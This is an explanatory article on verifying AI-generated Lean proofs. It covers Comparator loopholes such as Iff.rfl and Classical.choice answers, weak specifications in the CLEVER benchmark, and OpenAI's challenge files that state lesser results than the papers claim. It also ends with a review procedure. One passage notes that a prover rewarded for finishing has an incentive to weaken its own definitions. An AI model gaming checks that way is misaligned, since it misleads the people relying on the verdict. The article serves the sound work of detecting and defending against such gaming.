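`Iff.rfl` proves that a proposition is equivalent to itself. The type check passes because the Riemann hypothesis is a proposition, just as `True` is. The axiom check passes because the proof uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones. Comparator therefore accepts the file, but this doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

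The check has to look at how the submitter wrote `Answer` and accept it only if the compiled value is the constant `True` or the constant `False`. Requiring an extra proof that `Answer` equals `True` or `False` would not help, because in Lean's usual logic a general theorem proves this for every proposition without determining which one it equals. Changing the type to `Bool`, whose only values are true and false, also fails, because `Classical.choice` allows the definition "true if the Riemann hypothesis holds, otherwise false". Banning the name `RiemannHypothesis` is not enough either, since the submitter could use one of many known equivalent statements, such as an inequality about sums of divisors.

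The judge can do this by reading the answer, writing it into a copy of the challenge and running Comparator again with no hole. Joseph Myers raised this possibility in Rute's thread on the new verifier. Adamczewski avoids the hole altogether by accepting a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, neither of which the prover can edit. The Google DeepMind team that formalised the OEIS conjectures instead used an equivalence with a truth value that the prover could edit.

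Some answers have no standard form. Myers's example is Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for all possible first terms of a certain kind of infinite sequence. They are the numbers 6 · 12ᵃ · b, where b is divisible by neither 2 nor 5. People can write this set in many legitimate ways, so requiring an exact match with one of them would reject correct answers. But if any provably correct set is accepted, a submitter can answer "the set of all possible first terms", which is trivial to prove correct, so someone has to decide whether the submitted answer is more explicit than the question.

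Any number above 37 will do for `large`. A submitter could prove that such a number exists and define `large` as whatever `Classical.choice` returns. Comparator would accept this definition too, but nobody could read a number from it. A judge who wants to use the object, for example a graph with some rare property, has to ask for it in explicit form.

### Specifications for programs

If someone asks a model for a sorting program with a proof of correctness, the model might write a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns the empty list would meet it. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee et al., 2025) reports the same weakness in an earlier dataset with automatically generated specifications, some of which a program could meet by always returning zero.

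Their own benchmark has 161 problems from HumanEval, a well-known set of Python exercises. For each one, a person wrote a reference specification ψ* in Lean. The model works in four steps:

1. It writes its own specification ψ from the English description, without seeing ψ*.
2. It proves that ψ and ψ* are equivalent, so that a program f meets one exactly when it meets the other.
3. It writes a program π.
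4. It proves that π meets ψ*.

Hiding ψ* in step 1 rules out the trick with the Riemann hypothesis, because a model that could see the reference would copy it and prove the equivalence by `Iff.rfl`. The weak sorting specification fails at step 2 because the program that returns empty lists meets ψ but not ψ*. Step 4 uses the reference so that the verdict on the program does not depend on the model's specification. It also catches the case where no program can meet either specification. The two are then trivially equivalent and pass step 2, but nobody can complete step 4.

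In 2025, the best systems completed all four steps for one problem out of 161. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026) ran coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the same problems and completed 59. The reference specifications were the main obstacle. In its first run, Claude proved equivalence for 59 problems. It attributed 66 of the failures to an error in the reference, 22 to a description that could reasonably be read in two ways, and 9 to an error in its own specification alone.

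Sosso and colleagues eventually listed 80 reference specifications as arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. The creators' annotators had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing each other's work. If half of these short specifications still had errors, a judge should not rely on reading alone to check a long one.

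Even a correct reference can differ from another reasonable specification. For example, a description of a program that returns the largest element of a list may not mention the empty list. One author might let the program return anything in that case while another requires 0, so their specifications would not be equivalent. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading of 105 descriptions, and 15 of the 290 candidates it wrote matched the reference.

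Requiring equivalence is sensible for an exam, but a judge doesn't need it. If every program that meets ψ also meets the reference ψ*, a program proved correct for ψ is good enough. Of the 22 specifications that Claude attributed to a different reading, 15 were stronger than the reference in this sense.

A specification can be equivalent to the reference and still be wrong. On five problems where the audit had found fault with the reference or its helper definitions, at least one agent proved its own specification equivalent to the reference. Two authors can make the same mistake, particularly if the English description makes it likely.

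*VERINA* (2025), a competing benchmark, raises the more basic objection that anyone who already has a sound and complete reference specification has little reason to generate another. CLEVER's method can therefore measure how well models write specifications, but is little use to a customer who has only an English description.

Such a customer can test the specification on examples, which should include wrong outputs as well as right ones. The weak sorting specification correctly accepts `[1, 2, 3]` as the result of sorting `[3, 1, 2]`, so only a test with a wrong output such as `[]` exposes the weakness. Testing finds some faults with little effort but misses many. According to Sosso and colleagues, another team's automated testing of CLEVER's 161 specifications flagged 18.

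Another method is to prove consequences that a correct specification must have, using ψ alone and no facts about the particular program. For sorting, the output must be as long as the input. Where the task allows only one correct output for each input, there is a much stronger test:

if ψ(f) and ψ(g), then f = g.

If this holds, and a simple program that everybody trusts, such as insertion sort, also meets ψ, then every program that meets ψ computes the same outputs as insertion sort, which is what the customer wanted.

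### New definitions in mathematics

Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that research mathematics needs, so authors have to supply them. The Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two large examples. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Axiom's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, and what that theorem states depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. As of November 2026, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

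The author thinks the proof by Axiom's system is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence because the theorem asserts that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If somebody had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly and got a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. The post's own example of a bad statement, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows a, b and c to be zero, is also false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

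This evidence counts only against mistakes that make a theorem false. If the definition of "simple" were too narrow, or an entry on the list admitted groups that do not belong there, the theorem would still be true, but weaker than the real classification and easier to prove. A prover that writes its own definitions and is rewarded for finishing has an incentive to make mistakes of this kind.

Proving expected consequences helps to check these definitions too. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements, and no other simple group has that number. Proving that the group in the file is simple and has 7,920 elements would therefore confirm its definition, and no one would have to follow the construction. In Rute's thread on unsolved problems, Myers noted that a definition may need supporting lemmas that show it is correct before Mathlib can accept it. Google DeepMind was paying Yaël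 Dillies to write such lemmas, starting with random graphs and planar graphs.

### Extracting a statement from a finished project

Rute wanted a program to extract a challenge from long AI-written projects that come without one, and Böving called that a trap. Comparator always treats the challenge as correct, and extraction copies the project's mistakes into it.

The extracted file is still useful if a person reads it, as Rute recommended. Comparing it with the whole project then guards against errors in the extraction program, because the comparison would fail if the program had dropped a hypothesis or altered a definition. A person still needs to read the file even when the checker accepts the project.

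Like any trusted statement, the short file must not import the project. The judge should also compile the exact text that people will read. If the extraction program prints compiled terms, the submission's own printing rules may affect the text, but compiling it afresh and comparing the results will reveal any difference. If the short file has to keep some of the project's notation or instances, people need to read those too.

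Even a short file can be hard to match with a paper. Timothy Chow, in Rute's thread on unsolved problems, thought well-known conjectures were the easier case. He thought an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in an arbitrary preprint, even with a cooperative author. Elliot Glazer imagined a referee reviewing a paper that leaves one technical lemma to Lean, and doubted there was better advice for now than to consult an expert.

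### OpenAI's published challenge files

OpenAI's releases in 2026 put many mathematicians in this position. On 1 August, the company published ten results in a 249-page document, with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes the accompanying files. A directory called `ComparatorChallenges` holds the statements with `sorry` in place of proofs, and an index lists twelve main results with the Lean name, file and axioms of each, so an outsider knows which statements to read. The index marks them as "agent-reviewed", so at that point the comparison with the paper still relied on AI agents.

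A much larger release of 722 papers followed on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and more to come. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

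By November, Xena Project had a partial answer. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in commutative algebra, but its file in `ComparatorChallenges` states Corollary 5.4, a lesser result.

A successful Comparator run on that file would establish the corollary. It would be no evidence for Lech's conjecture, though a reader who knew only that "paper 194 passed Comparator" might think it was. OpenAI supplied both the challenge and the proof, so the challenge becomes a trusted statement only when someone else has compared it with the paper. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, puts a "Lean" badge on every group of papers with a formalisation, but the badge does not show which theorem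 the Lean code states.

OpenAI was more explicit in December, when it released six papers on exotic four-spheres. These are spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and a single one disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean theorem is the negation of that conjecture. OpenAI's release note lists what the theorem doesn't cover, including the result that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. The Lean proof counts objects called monopoles, while the lead paper uses an invariant from Khovanov homology. Specialists therefore still have to check the paper's argument, even though the Lean proof settles the conjecture.

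### A review procedure

The steps below are ordered from least to most effort. They are for a reader who has a paper and a Lean project but no statement from a third party.

1. Write out the paper's main theorem with all its hypotheses before opening the Lean files. Then find the Lean theorem and decide which result in the paper it corresponds to. For paper 194, this step would have been enough to show that the Lean code does not cover the main result.

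2. Compile the whole project from source in a sandbox, and discard any compiled files that came with it. Get Lean and Mathlib from their official sources, in the versions that the project names. This can take serious hardware. Xena Project's author ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and finished on a borrowed machine with 96 cores. Versions matter too. When Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* rechecked 26 Lean files from its own website under the newest Lean, two no longer compiled and eight theorems in the others listed an axiom that the site had not mentioned.

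3. List the definitions behind the compiled theorem, following them down until only Lean's and Mathlib's remain. Everything that occurs only in proofs drops out. For the exotic sphere, the reader needs to know what the file means by a smooth four-dimensional manifold and can ignore the monopoles. For the classification of finite simple groups, this step reduces more than 250,000 lines to about 5,600.

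4. Read the theorem first, with all its parameters displayed, and work downwards, noting what each definition ought to mean. Then check the definitions from the bottom up, starting with those that use only Mathlib. A definition can look right until one reads the definitions it relies on, as the altered `InOrder` beneath `Sorted` did. Spend the most time on mistakes that would weaken the theorem, such as a condition in a hypothesis that is too narrow or a property in the conclusion that is too easy to satisfy. Check zero, the empty set and division by zero, which Lean's library defines as 0.

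5. Test the definitions in a new file that imports them without the main proof. Find an example that satisfies all the theorem's hypotheses at once, an object that each new definition should exclude, and a known theorem that should follow from it. Language models can help with this. In the CLEVER audit they found errors that human reviewers had missed, and a person can check a counterexample whoever proposed it. A model's report that it found no errors is much weaker evidence.

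6. Put the theorem and the definitions from step 3 into a file that imports only Mathlib, and read that file once more in full. Take it and the project's source to a clean machine, compile both from scratch and run Comparator with the short file as the challenge. If the theorem is easy to state, write the challenge independently and derive it from the project's theorem, as Rute suggested.

7. Publish the short file with the verdict, the versions of Lean and Mathlib, and a sentence on which result it covers. Authors easily claim too much at this stage. Six kernels accepted all of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files, yet thirteen statements on its web pages went further than the theorems in those files.
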